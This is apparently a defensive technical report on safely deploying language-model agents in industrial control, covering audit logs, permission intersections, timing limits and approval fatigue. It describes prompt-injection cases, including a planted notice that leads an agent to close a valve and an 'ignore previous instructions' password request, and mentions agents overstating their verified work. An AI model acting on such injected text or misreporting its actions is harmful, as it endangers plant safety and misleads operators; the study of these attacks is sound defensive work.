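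However, the process stayed in the warning condition for at least five seconds in 40 of those 62 runs, so it would be wrong to treat them all as harmless. An operator therefore needs a record of both what the process did and whether the agent achieved its goal.

Even four records do not prove that a particular write caused a particular effect, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that they do. They ran every combination of controller and process for an hour with no agent, and neither the warning condition nor the full objective occurred. This makes it much more likely that the agents caused what happened later. A waterworks has no equivalent comparison, because demand changes from hour to hour and the flow might have fallen anyway.

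The laboratory's process log also came straight from the simulator, so it was correct even if an agent altered the sensor readings that the PLC received. At a real plant, the historian usually depends on the same sensors and controllers as everything else. A separate flow meter with its own connection would be worth having for an important pump.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Zhou and colleagues exclude the agent's statements from scoring because a model's claims about the controller and its own progress may be unreliable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists some ways language models go wrong: they fabricate answers, lose track of a task over long contexts and often misstate their confidence. In Liu and colleagues' sorting station, an agent's deployment report overstated what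 it had verified.

An agent can leave a misleading record through an honest mistake. If the relay server replies "OK", the model may write in a maintenance ticket that it has reduced the pump's speed, although it saw only the reply. Someone who later finds the ticket might take it as confirmation, when its only evidence is that "OK".

The entries in an agent's trace that ordinary software writes when it carries out a tool call are good evidence of what the agent requested and sent. The model's own text is less reliable and is better treated as a lead, but it may be the only clue to why the agent did something. Anthropic used such text when it investigated the break-ins during its tests.

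Long transcripts also make an agent's actions hard to reconstruct. Five transcripts from PLCBench came to nearly a megabyte of text, though the runs contained no more than 448 actions in total. Much of the text was repeated instructions, file paths and raw values. An agent that schedules pumps all year would produce far more, and the one reading that explains a bad decision could be very hard to find.

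The full transcript may also differ from what the model received. When the history in PLCBench approached the limit of what the model could take in, the program shortened the older parts. It thinned out monitoring readings and cut the middle from long tool results, while leaving the most recent steps intact. It stored the complete transcript separately, along with a note of which steps it had shortened and a hash of the version it sent. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data changes.)

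Such a note is useful mainly because it prevents false conclusions. Suppose the utility's agent reads a low tank level at 06:00 but still slows the pump at 09:03. Anyone who reads the full transcript will think the agent ignored the low reading. But if the program had already cut that reading from the prompt, the fault lies in how the program manages the history, and a stricter instruction to the model would not fix it.

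### A minimal record of one action

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) finds that agent frameworks produce inconsistent logs that are poorly suited to auditing. It sketches a standard record for each step an agent takes, which Chu says still needs validation. The record identifies the step and its place in the plan, the people and organisations behind the agent, and the agent's configuration. It also covers the information behind the decision, the type of action, how reversible it is and who authorised it.

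The proposal stops too early for a plant because it has no fields for the controller's reply or the response of the process. It also stores the content of an action only as a hash. An investigator could use the hash to check that a separately stored copy of the command is genuine, but could not read the setpoint from the record alone. With those gaps filled from PLCBench's scoring, the record of the 09:03 change might look like this.

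| Field | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | A-5521, step 4 of session 318 | Agent's program |
| Agent | Pump scheduler 2.3, with a hash of its configuration | Agent's program |
| Authority | Night-rate schedule, approved by the operations manager | System that grants permissions |
| Basis for the decision | Hash of the prompt as sent; tank level of 4.2 metres, measured at 14:02:20 UTC | Agent's program |
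| Requested change | Pump 2 setpoint from 1,300 to 1,100; reversible | Agent's program |
| Sending | 14:03:10 UTC, clock accurate to 0.1 seconds | Relay server |
| Controller's reply | Accepted; SCADA read back 1,100 at 14:03:15 UTC | SCADA |
| Process response | Flow fell from 92 to 70 litres per second by 14:05 UTC | Historian or separate flow meter |
| Integrity | Digital signature on each entry | Log server |

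The last column is as important as the other two because, if the agent's program filled in every row, the record would only repeat the agent's own account. The program also cannot supply the later entries when it sends the command, since they arrive seconds or minutes afterwards. The log server uses the action identifier to attach them to the right record. How long it should wait for them depends on the process. A flow meter reacts within seconds, while the tank's level may take an hour to show a clear change.

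Some rows can't be filled in, because an old PLC may store a value without confirming it, or the utility may have no meter on a particular pipe. Those rows should read "unknown". A default of "success" would hide the cases an investigator most needs to see.

A signature can show that a log entry was altered, but it can't restore the entry if someone deletes it. In one of Shibbir and Tosh's staged attacks, a simulated insider replaced the PLC's program, put the original back and then wiped the historian's data for the period in between. The utility should therefore keep a copy of the log where neither the agent nor the plant's ordinary accounts can delete it.

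It should also limit who can read that copy. In another PLCBench experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave agents more detailed information about the process. Among the runs with a process-linked write, the share that achieved the harmful objective rose from 44% to 64%. They recommend that access to detailed monitoring data not automatically include permission to write. The program that runs the utility's agent must be able to add entries to the combined log, but the agent doesn't need to read the rest of it.

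## How should an agent's permissions work across systems that define permission differently?

In the record of the 09:03 change in pump speed, the authority row contains a night-rate schedule approved by the operations manager. At a typical utility, no existing system could fill in that row, because none stores any information about the schedule or about a manager authorizing an agent to carry it out.

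### How each domain expresses permission

In IT, permission usually starts with an account. An administrator gives the account a role, such as maintenance planner, which carries a set of rights. NIST explains that this saves work because people change jobs more often than the duties of a job change. A finer method, attribute-based access control, also uses facts such as the requester's location. After login, software often receives a token, a digital pass that expires after minutes or hours. OAuth, a common standard for tokens, expresses rights as scopes, such as permission to read files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a scope does not specify which files the task needs, who may receive them or when the task is over.

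In OT, permission depends much more on where a machine is. ISA/IEC 62443, the main series of industrial security standards, divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar risks. Zones communicate through conduits, which the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2020) defines as groups of communication channels that share the same security requirements. The plant's owner assesses the risk of each zone and conduit and gives each a target security level. According to the IEC, another part of the series contains the detailed technical requirements for control systems.

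The water utility might put its PLCs and SCADA server in one zone and its business network in another. In NIST's example architecture, all traffic between the two goes through a buffer network called a demilitarised zone, which would be a good place for the relay server. The firewall rules determine which machines may communicate, regardless of the agent's reason for changing a pump's speed.

Inside a plant zone, checks on individuals are often weaker, sometimes for good reason. Operators on a shift may share one account so that nobody has to log in during an emergency.

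Some controllers also have a physical key switch. According to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with six other US agencies, the "run" position prevents remote modification, and staff should switch out of it only to update the controller. They should also check the program before switching back, because that locks in whatever is loaded. An agent can't turn the key by sending a message, so the switch is an unusually strong control. But it mainly protects the program. SCADA normally has to change setpoints while a controller is running, so the key would not stop the utility's agent from changing the pump's speed.

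Many controllers accept commands without checking who sent them. In guidance from February 2026, reported by MeriTalk, CISA said that many operators still use industrial protocols without basic authentication, although secure versions have existed for over two decades. An operator can put a gateway in front of old equipment to authenticate traffic, but Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* explains that the gateway does not protect communications beyond its coverage. Someone who plugs a laptop in behind the gateway could still send commands to the equipment.

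For an outside service, permission is usually a key and a contract. The key identifies the utility as a customer but doesn't show whether an agent or an engineer made the request. The contract might limit the number of requests and disclaim liability for wrong prices. That disclaimer matters more once an agent can change a pump's speed in response to a price.

### Why correct permissions can be unsafe together

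Suppose every administrator at the utility has set the agent's permissions carefully. The price key can only fetch prices. The firewall lets the agent's server reach the relay server and nothing else in the plant. The agent's SCADA account covers one pump and one valve. An auditor who examined each permission separately would probably approve them all.

Yet the agent has connected two zones that the network was designed to keep apart. No packet from the price service can reach SCADA, but the service's text can reach the model, and the model's output can reach SCADA. In ISA/IEC 62443 terms, the agent acts as a conduit whose risk nobody has assessed. The firewall does little to prevent this because every connection the agent makes is legitimate.

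A conventional scheduling program also reads prices and writes setpoints, but with far less risk. If it receives a sentence instead of a number, it reports an error, whereas a language model might follow the sentence as an instruction.

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar problem in offices, where an agent may have permission to read a sensitive file and to send email, and can leak the file by doing both. They argue that whether an action is allowed should depend on what the agent has already read and done, as well as on the action itself.

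### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose the price service's response includes a notices field, which one night contains a message that customers who pump water to storage must isolate their pipelines by 23:15 to keep the cheap rate. An intruder at the price company may have written it. Because the agent's goal is to keep costs low, the model might ask to isolate the pipeline while the pump is running at full speed, which could cause a pressure surge.

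The notice is dangerous because it fits the agent's task. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) compared crude injections with ones that presented the same forbidden action as necessary for the user's request. This rewording raised one model's rate of attempts from 3% to 46%. In a separate test of 27 models with the more plausible wording, cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average and flagship models in 19%, though one flagship model never did. These were attempts in a sealed test environment, so the rates show how often a model would request a forbidden action, not how often an attack would succeed. A better model would help the utility, but an average of 19% is far too high for a valve with no other protection.

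A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone uses to do what they have no right to do themselves. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the term when an agent carries out a user's request by using its own permission to access a resource that the user isn't permitted to access. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which has access, provides them.

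This can happen without an attacker. Suppose the utility lets its agent read replies to the maintenance tickets it opens. A technician replies, "Please run pump 2 at 1,450 while I check the flow meter." The technician is logged in properly and has a sensible reason, but isn't authorized to change pump speeds. If the agent complies with such requests, anyone who can reply to a ticket can change the pump's speed.

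Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an agent acts on text that has no authority as if it had the user's. This view is useful because it suggests that the utility can check who authorised the valve to close, without having to recognise every malicious sentence. It would be unwise to leave that check to the model, because Reid and colleagues observe that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

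### Union and intersection

The easiest way to set up an agent is to give it a credential for each system. The agent may then do anything that any of those credentials allows, at any time and for any reason.

A safer rule uses the intersection. The agent may take an action only if four conditions all allow it:

- **P**, the rights of the person who delegated the task
- **G**, the agent's own grant, which is the most it may ever do
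- **T**, the scope of the present task
- **S**, the state of the plant at that moment

The permitted actions are P ∩ G ∩ T ∩ S. Proposals for office agents already contain versions of the first three conditions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* concludes that an agent should act with the user's permissions rather than its own higher ones. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a design that converts a user's authorisation into a grant limited by purpose, operation and data destination. An agent can pass part of this grant to another agent but cannot add to it. The fourth condition matters much more in a plant, where closing a valve may be harmless or destructive depending on when it happens.

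At the water utility, the operations manager may operate the valve and run any pump at up to 1,450 revolutions per minute. The agent's grant allows it to operate the valve and run pump 2 at 900 to 1,350 revolutions per minute. The night-rate task covers only the speed of pump 2. A rule about the plant's state allows the valve to close only when the flow is below 10 litres per second.

At 23:15 the model reads the false notice and requests that the valve close. Under the union of rights, only the SCADA account matters. It includes the valve, so SCADA sends the command. The intersection gives a different result:

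| Condition | Does it allow the valve to close? |
|---|---|
| Manager's rights | Yes |
| Agent's grant | Yes, because the agent sometimes isolates leaks |
| Task's scope | No, the night-rate task covers only the pump's speed |
| Plant's state | No, the flow is 92 litres per second |
| **Result** | **Refused** |

Either condition alone would have blocked the closure, but the utility needs both. Suppose a pipe really does leak the following week, and the manager assigns the agent to isolate it. The first three conditions now allow the closure, and only the condition on the plant's state prevents a surge. The agent must first slow the pump and wait for the flow to fall, so whoever defines the leak task has to include the pump in its scope.

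The rule also covers the technician's ticket, provided the check treats the technician as the person making the request. That can be difficult because the model receives the manager's instructions and the technician's reply in the same prompt. A simpler arrangement is to let only an approved schedule or a direct order from an authorised person create a task. The agent could then use a ticket as information, but the ticket could not expand the agent's permissions.

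The intersection cannot stop every bad action. If the price service falsely reports a low price for an expensive hour, the agent may raise the pump to 1,300, and all four conditions could allow it. The utility would lose money, though the pump would stay within safe limits.

The conditions also depend on reliable information. Surapani and colleagues warn that a check may rely on facts produced by the model it is supposed to control. The check should therefore read the flow directly rather than accept a figure in the agent's request. Even then, NIST notes that many sensors and other field devices cannot be authenticated, so someone could falsify the reading.

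Defining the task's scope is difficult too. Surapani and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to turn a request in ordinary language into limits that a machine can enforce and a person can understand. This is easier in a plant, because a pumping task involves a known list of equipment and engineers already know the safe range for most of it, whereas "Deal with these invoices" could involve almost any recipient or amount.

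### Checking every action

The intersection only works if something checks it each time the agent acts. The plant's state can change within seconds, so a check when the agent starts at 21:50 is a poor guide to whether it should operate a valve at 23:15. Zero trust, a security approach that official guidance now applies to OT, likewise doesn't base trust on a machine's place on the network.

Common software for building agents does less than this by default. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three can limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each request against a policy before carrying it out. For example, a toolkit may check that a pump speed is a number but still accept 9,000 when the policy sets a lower limit. Developers can add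 a policy check themselves. The audit covers only the defaults in particular versions of the code.

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, such a check for payments. It rejects a request unless the policy covers the tool, every restricted value is on an approved list, and any amount of money is within a limit. Some requests also need a unique key, so that a repeated request does not trigger a second payment. If ScopeGate hits an error, it rejects the request.

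The final version blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and 29 by a model that was told why each attempt was refused and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate requests in the test, but ten is too few to show how often it would obstruct normal work.

An early version contained a mistake that a plant engineer could easily repeat. Computers have a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether this value is greater than a limit returns false, so a rule that refuses speeds above 1,350 would let it through, with unpredictable effects on the pump. A rule that permits only real numbers from 900 to 1,350 would block it.

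The model must also be unable to change the policy. In ScopeGate, injected text can change the account that the model asks to pay but not the list of approved accounts. Mellafe Zuvic goes further and rules out any policy derived from a model's output, even one that staff prepared in advance. Many companies won't accept such a strict rule, because so many engineers use AI to draft configuration files. However, the rule is easy to follow for a pump's speed limits, which staff can copy from the manufacturer's manual as two numbers.

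### Identity, expiry and separate agents

An agent needs its own identity, both to help investigators and to let the utility shut it out. If it shares the operators' SCADA account, the utility can't disable its access without locking out the operators too. A separate account solves this in SCADA, but an old PLC has no accounts, so the utility would have to make the relay server the agent's only route to the PLC and check the agent's identity on that server.

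The identity should also be traceable to a person. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that every step in a chain of agents carry cryptographic proof that its authority came from a human grant. When a timer starts the utility's agent, that person is the manager who approved the schedule, even if the manager isn't working at the time.

Unregistered agents have no such link. An engineer creates an unregistered agent by connecting an AI tool with a personal login, and Surapani and colleagues argue that burdensome rules encourage this. Registering an agent should therefore be easier than avoiding registration.

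Delegated authority should expire, but in a plant the exact time matters. If the agent's permission had ended with the cheap rate at 09:00, the check would have refused the agent's 09:03 command to slow the pump, and the PLC would have kept the pump at 1,300 through the expensive hours. Expiry stops the agent from sending new commands but does not undo the ones it has already sent. The permission could run until 09:30, or the utility could program the PLC to return to a default speed by itself.

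If the manager withdraws permission during the night, the change must take effect immediately. Reid and colleagues stress that the withdrawal must interrupt agents already at work. They also describe orphaned agents, which keep running after someone stops the agent supervising them. *DelegateGuard* addresses this by making revocation cascade, so withdrawing a grant also withdraws every grant derived from it.

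Too many approval requests cause a different problem. Surapani and colleagues warn that people tire of them and start granting broad permissions that the system saves. A manager woken at 02:00 to approve a change of 20 revolutions per minute would be tempted to do the same.

The utility can further reduce the risk of injection by using separate agents for reading and writing. The reading agent handles price notices and tickets but has no access to SCADA. The writing agent can change the pump's speed but never receives outside text. Ordinary software between them passes on only data in a fixed format, such as 24 hourly prices within a plausible range, so it would block the false notice about the valve.

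This separation fails if the first agent can send the second an ordinary message. Surapani and colleagues describe such a failure in an office. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one email contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that the user gave it permission only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

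A fixed form also discards some of the information that makes a language model useful. The reading agent could turn a festival notice into "20% more demand in district 3 on Saturday", but an unusual request from the fire service might not fit any field. An operator would have to handle it, which is probably right for a request that unusual.

### A role-based proposal for industrial agents

*Securing AI Agents* (Ganie, 2025) proposes role-based access control for agents on MYWAI, an industrial AI platform. The roles belong to the people who use the agents. Administrators manage the system, users build and run agents, and clients mostly view results. At login, each person receives a token with their role, its permissions and an expiry time. The platform checks each request against the token and records the result.

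Ganie tested the design with three agents. One retrieved manuals and logs, another predicted equipment failures from sensor data, and the third answered questions.

| Test | No access control | Roles | Roles and two-step login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised requests blocked | 0 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Successful prompt injections | 22 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Average response time | 32 ms | 41 ms | 55 ms |

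The first row is good evidence that roles can keep people from using functions they should not use. For example, the platform could stop a client from changing an agent's configuration. The added delay is small for an agent that answers questions.

The second row is much less convincing. Ganie's injections were queries that someone typed, such as a request to ignore previous instructions and reveal a database password. Checking the user's role makes sense there because the user is the attacker. In the case of the false price notice, the user is the operations manager, who is authorized to use the agent, and the harmful text arrives later through a permitted tool, so the role check would pass. Two-step login does not change how a model responds to text either, so the fall from six successes to one probably means that fewer attackers reached the agent.

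The tested agents also couldn't write to controllers, so the results can't show whether roles would prevent a dangerous setpoint. A role grants the same permissions regardless of the flow in a pipe. Roles suit staff whose duties stay the same for months, whereas an agent may schedule pumps one hour and isolate a leak the next. Ganie's proposal could supply the first condition of the intersection, the person's rights, but the utility would still need the other three.

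### Standards for agent identity

NIST is working on guidance for agent identity, but it doesn't yet cover industrial plants. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). They want access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to specific users, and track where its prompts and data came from.

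The draft relies mostly on established IT standards. OAuth would handle permissions, SPIFFE would give running software a cryptographic identity, and SCIM would create and remove identities across several systems. OAuth is already the main way to authorise access under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Booth and colleagues also list Next Generation Access Control, which can change permissions in response to events and so would suit a rule that depends on the flow in a pipeline.

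The draft by Booth and colleagues leaves the hardest questions open: how to establish least privilege, meaning only the access a task needs, for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its actions. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk scheduled for 10 November. That description still referred to the demonstration as planned.

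The suggested uses are office productivity, security analysis and software development. A water utility could adopt the resulting standards for its ticketing system and perhaps its relay server. It would still have to work out how a token that expires at 09:30 should govern access to a controller that has no accounts and accepts any command it receives.

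## Is there time to check an agent's action before it has physical effects?

Permission checks take time, and the plant keeps running while they happen. Some actions can wait for approval, but others can cause damage within seconds, so the utility needs to set safe limits on those before the agent acts.

### From milliseconds to half an hour

Protective relays make some of the fastest decisions in a power system. They detect a fault on a line and open a circuit breaker. A trip signal from one relay to another may have to arrive within 3 milliseconds. A PLC's control cycle takes milliseconds to minutes, and SCADA readings arrive seconds to a minute apart.

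The response times of AI models vary similarly widely. In a study of self-driving cars, *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a small learned controller took 1.24 to 1.45 milliseconds per decision, while a small language model took up to 1.26 seconds. Larger models can be much slower. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests models on games that keep running while they think, reports about 19 seconds per response for GPT-6.1-sol. At that speed, the water utility's agent would need almost a minute to request the tank level, then the electricity price, then a new pump speed.

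Engineers allow people much longer. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) cites an industry guideline that gives operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. In that time, the operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The figure is a design margin, and a practised operator may need only a minute or two. But engineers can only estimate human performance, not calculate it (ISA, 2016).

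### Why the slowest response matters most

An average delay is a poor guide to whether a control is safe. *Configuring the safety program*, a manual for Siemens safety controllers, tells engineers to always assume the maximum response time and to make sure it is shorter than the time the process can safely go without control.

Suppose a check on the agent's commands takes two seconds on average, but a minute once in every thousand times. If the agent makes 50 changes a day, a command will be delayed by a minute about once every 20 days. That delay would be a nuisance for a pumping schedule, but a command that must stop a pump within ten seconds would arrive too late.

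Varying response times cause trouble even when every response arrives before the deadline. Engineers can allow for a constant delay because they know how far the process will have moved. If the delay keeps changing, the same correction may be too strong one time and too weak the next. In the driving study, the learned controller's response time hardly varied, while the language model's ranged from almost nothing to more than a second. According to the study, the language model is still fast enough for occasional tactical decisions, which is reasonable if something faster handles the braking.

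Running the model in the cloud adds network delays to the time the model itself takes. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* describes these delays as unpredictable and warns that the connection may fail altogether. A response might then never arrive, so the utility has to decide in advance how long to wait and what the pump should do if that time runs out.

### Two conditions

To stop a bad action after it has started, the utility must meet this condition:

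**detection time + decision time + correction time < time until harm**

The right-hand side is close to what engineers call the process safety time. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines this in *Process Safety Time* as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. Akintoye and Harrow estimate it by dividing the remaining margin by the rate of change. If a vessel is 4 bar below its pressure limit and the pressure is rising by 0.5 bar a minute, there are eight minutes left. They then check the estimate with a simulation, because the rate may change as the fault develops.

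People disagree about when to start counting the available time. In EEMUA's definition it starts at the failure, but in Akintoye and Harrow's formula it starts at the alarm, which may sound much later. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee for the safety standard IEC 61511 says people often misuse the term, and describes plans for a new one, "maximum equipment response time". For an agent's command, the safest choice is to start counting when the equipment receives it and to include any wait for the alarm as detection time.

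Approval beforehand has a different condition:

**time from reading to action < time for which the reading still holds**

*The World Won't Wait* calls the left-hand side the action age. It includes the model's response time, and waiting for a person's approval would add to it. The right-hand side depends on how fast the process is changing and how much change the decision can tolerate.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) measures the same problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. It calls a step stale if the screen changes significantly between the agent's last screenshot and its action. A stricter measure counts only changes around where the agent is about to click. The stricter measure suits a plant better, because a pumping decision depends on the tank's level but not on every other reading in the control room. The utility could store the relevant readings with each approval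 request, take them again just before sending the command, and cancel the request if they have changed too much.

### A tank that fills slowly

Suppose the agent sets the pump too fast on a quiet night. The tank has a floor area of 200 square metres, the water is 0.6 metres below the overflow, and water enters 240 cubic metres an hour faster than it leaves. The level rises by 240 ÷ 200 = 1.2 metres an hour, or 2 centimetres a minute, so the tank overflows after 30 minutes.

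A person can intervene in that time. If SCADA takes a minute to show the problem, the operator takes ten minutes to work out the cause and the pump takes another minute to slow down, 18 minutes still remain before the tank overflows. But if the alarm sounds only when the water is 0.3 metres below the overflow, the operator has 15 minutes, which is less than the guideline allows, so the float switch that cuts power to the pump is still worth having.

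A manager can also approve the action beforehand, but only by responding quickly. If the decision can tolerate a 10-centimetre change in level, a reading is usable for five minutes. A manager who answers the phone after 12 minutes would be approving a pump speed based on a reading that is now off by 24 centimetres.

Waiting for approval can be dangerous. If an agent asks to slow a pump that is filling a tank and nobody answers, the tank can overflow while the request is pending. It would be safer to require approval for raising the pump's speed above the usual range and let the agent lower it within set limits without asking.

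### A valve that closes quickly

The same agent can close the valve on the pipeline, which is 2 kilometres long. When a valve closes, the water next to it stops first, and the moving water behind compresses it. The rise in pressure travels back along the pipe as a wave, here at 1,000 metres a second. At the far end it reflects, and it returns as a fall in pressure that relieves the load on the valve. With pipe length *L* and wave speed *a*, the round trip takes:

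2*L*/*a* = 2 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000 = 4 seconds

If the valve stops the flow in less than four seconds, the relief comes too late to reduce the peak. For water moving at 1 metre a second, the pressure then rises by about:

density × wave speed × change in velocity = 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals, or 1 megapascal (MPa)

That is roughly the pressure under 100 metres of water, on top of the pipe's normal pressure.

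No operator could detect and reverse this in time. A SCADA server that polls every five seconds might not take its next reading until after the peak, and GPT-6.1-sol would still be generating its first response. A governance layer that adds a fraction of a second of delay could refuse the command before the valve began to close, but could do very little after that. A person could also approve the closure earlier, perhaps an hour before planned maintenance, but that approval would not control how fast the valve moves, and the flow might have changed by then.

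The protection therefore has to be local and already in place. One option is a minimum valve closing time, which engineers can set with gearing or in the PLC. If the flow fell steadily over 60 seconds, the pressure would rise by only about 4/60 of 1 MPa, or 0.07 MPa. Many valves cut most of the flow near the end of their travel, so an engineer would probably set a longer closing time.

The other limit is the utility's rule that the valve may close only when the flow is below 10 litres per second. If the usual 92 litres per second corresponds to 1 metre a second, 10 litres per second is about 0.11 metres a second, and even an instant closure would raise the pressure by only about 0.11 MPa. The PLC should enforce this rule using a flow meter wired directly to it, so the rule still works if the network fails.

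### Faults that leave a few minutes

Many hazards in a plant develop more slowly than the pressure surge but faster than the overflowing tank. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column, where language-model agents respond to equipment faults. The agents can start standby pumps or change setpoints but cannot override the safety equipment. The paper also simulates each fault without an agent to find when the safety equipment would stop the plant. Together with separate tests of how quickly monitoring software could confirm a fault, these runs show roughly how much time is left to decide and act.

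| Fault | Time to confirm | Time to plant stop | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux pump stops | 2 min | 6.9 min | 4.9 min |
| Condenser loses cooling | 1.5 min | 13.2 min | 11.7 min |
| Hydrogen vent gradually loses capacity | 8.5 min | 167.8 min | 159.3 min |
| Pressure sensor reads too low | 1 min | 187.5 min | 186.5 min |

The five minutes left after the pump failure are enough for a few calls to a language model. But in one of the designs that Vyas and Mercangöz tested, the agent may make up to four proposals, and a second call to the model judges each one. Four proposals would therefore take eight calls, which at 19 seconds each is about two and a half minutes, half the available time. Adding a person's approval would leave very little time for the correction.

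More time does not always help. The researchers found that none of the single actions they evaluated would have prevented the stop after the loss of condenser cooling.

The simulated plant also waited while the agents worked out their responses, so their recoveries are not evidence that they could act in time. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) separates the ability to act correctly from the ability to act in time by testing models under different clocks. With a paused clock, the environment stands still until the model answers. With a wall clock, it advances by the model's actual response time. A utility should ask for wall-clock test results before relying on an agent to deal with faults.

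People would struggle to meet many of these deadlines too. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three hazards in a plant that makes para-xylene, a chemical used in plastics, and found that all three left far less time than the guideline's minimum. They concluded that an alarm and an operator could not count as effective safety protection against any of the three hazards.

### Alarms and automation bias

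When there is time to ask a person for approval, asking is useful only if that person is likely to notice a bad action. There is little evidence on this from control rooms. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They analysed results from 87 participants, in four groups with different kinds of support. One group had an AI system that detected faults early and recommended what to do.

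In the two simpler scenarios, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster than a group with the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI. In the hardest scenario, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. The AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not make clearly fewer errors. Prioritising the alarms did reduce errors there, compared with a group without that help, but the statistical evidence is modest. It was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, and chance alone would probably make one or two look significant. An agent's approval request adds another message to the operator's screen, possibly when there are already too many.

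Operators may also show automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

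Expertise only partly protects people from accepting an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. After ten correct suggestions had built up trust, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. A control-room operator has live readings to compare with the agent's proposal, so these percentages don't transfer directly. But an agent that has been right for months would have built up far more trust than ten correct cases could.

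### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment on approving agents' actions, though the company has a commercial interest in the result. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers used Anthropic's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

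The testers had nothing at stake, so an engineer at a real plant would probably be more careful. The decline over a session is more worrying, because operators get tired too. The automatic check did much better but still missed about one dangerous command in nine, which is far too many for a valve with no local limits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

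In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. This figure probably overstates their carelessness, because it includes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many may have wanted. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

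Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules beforehand, which should have settled most decisions, but they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came back to them for approval. A utility that writes "ask the operator" beside every difficult action could make the same mistake.

Some users avoid approval requests altogether by switching on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105, including 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports concern that attackers could tire reviewers to get a harmful action approved.

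Asking a human reviewer to approve fewer actions may be safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer received all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones went ahead. When the reviewer received only the riskiest 64% of actions, that figure fell to 42%, even though some dangerous actions now skipped review. The result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, and nobody has measured such a curve for plant operators, but it shows how a rule requiring more review could let more dangerous actions go ahead.

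### What an approver needs to know

An approver also has to understand the likely effect of an action. In 31 of the file-damage reports, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the broader point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, "Close valve 3" looks routine, but the operator would have a reason to refuse if the request added that 92 litres per second is flowing and that pressure may rise by 1 MPa. Ordinary software, not the agent's model, should supply both figures.

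People may also examine plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of proposed plans. Some of those rejections must reflect preferences rather than safety concerns, and most of the commands were probably harmless. Even so, a manager is more likely to carefully review one pumping schedule at 17:00 than 30 small changes during the night.

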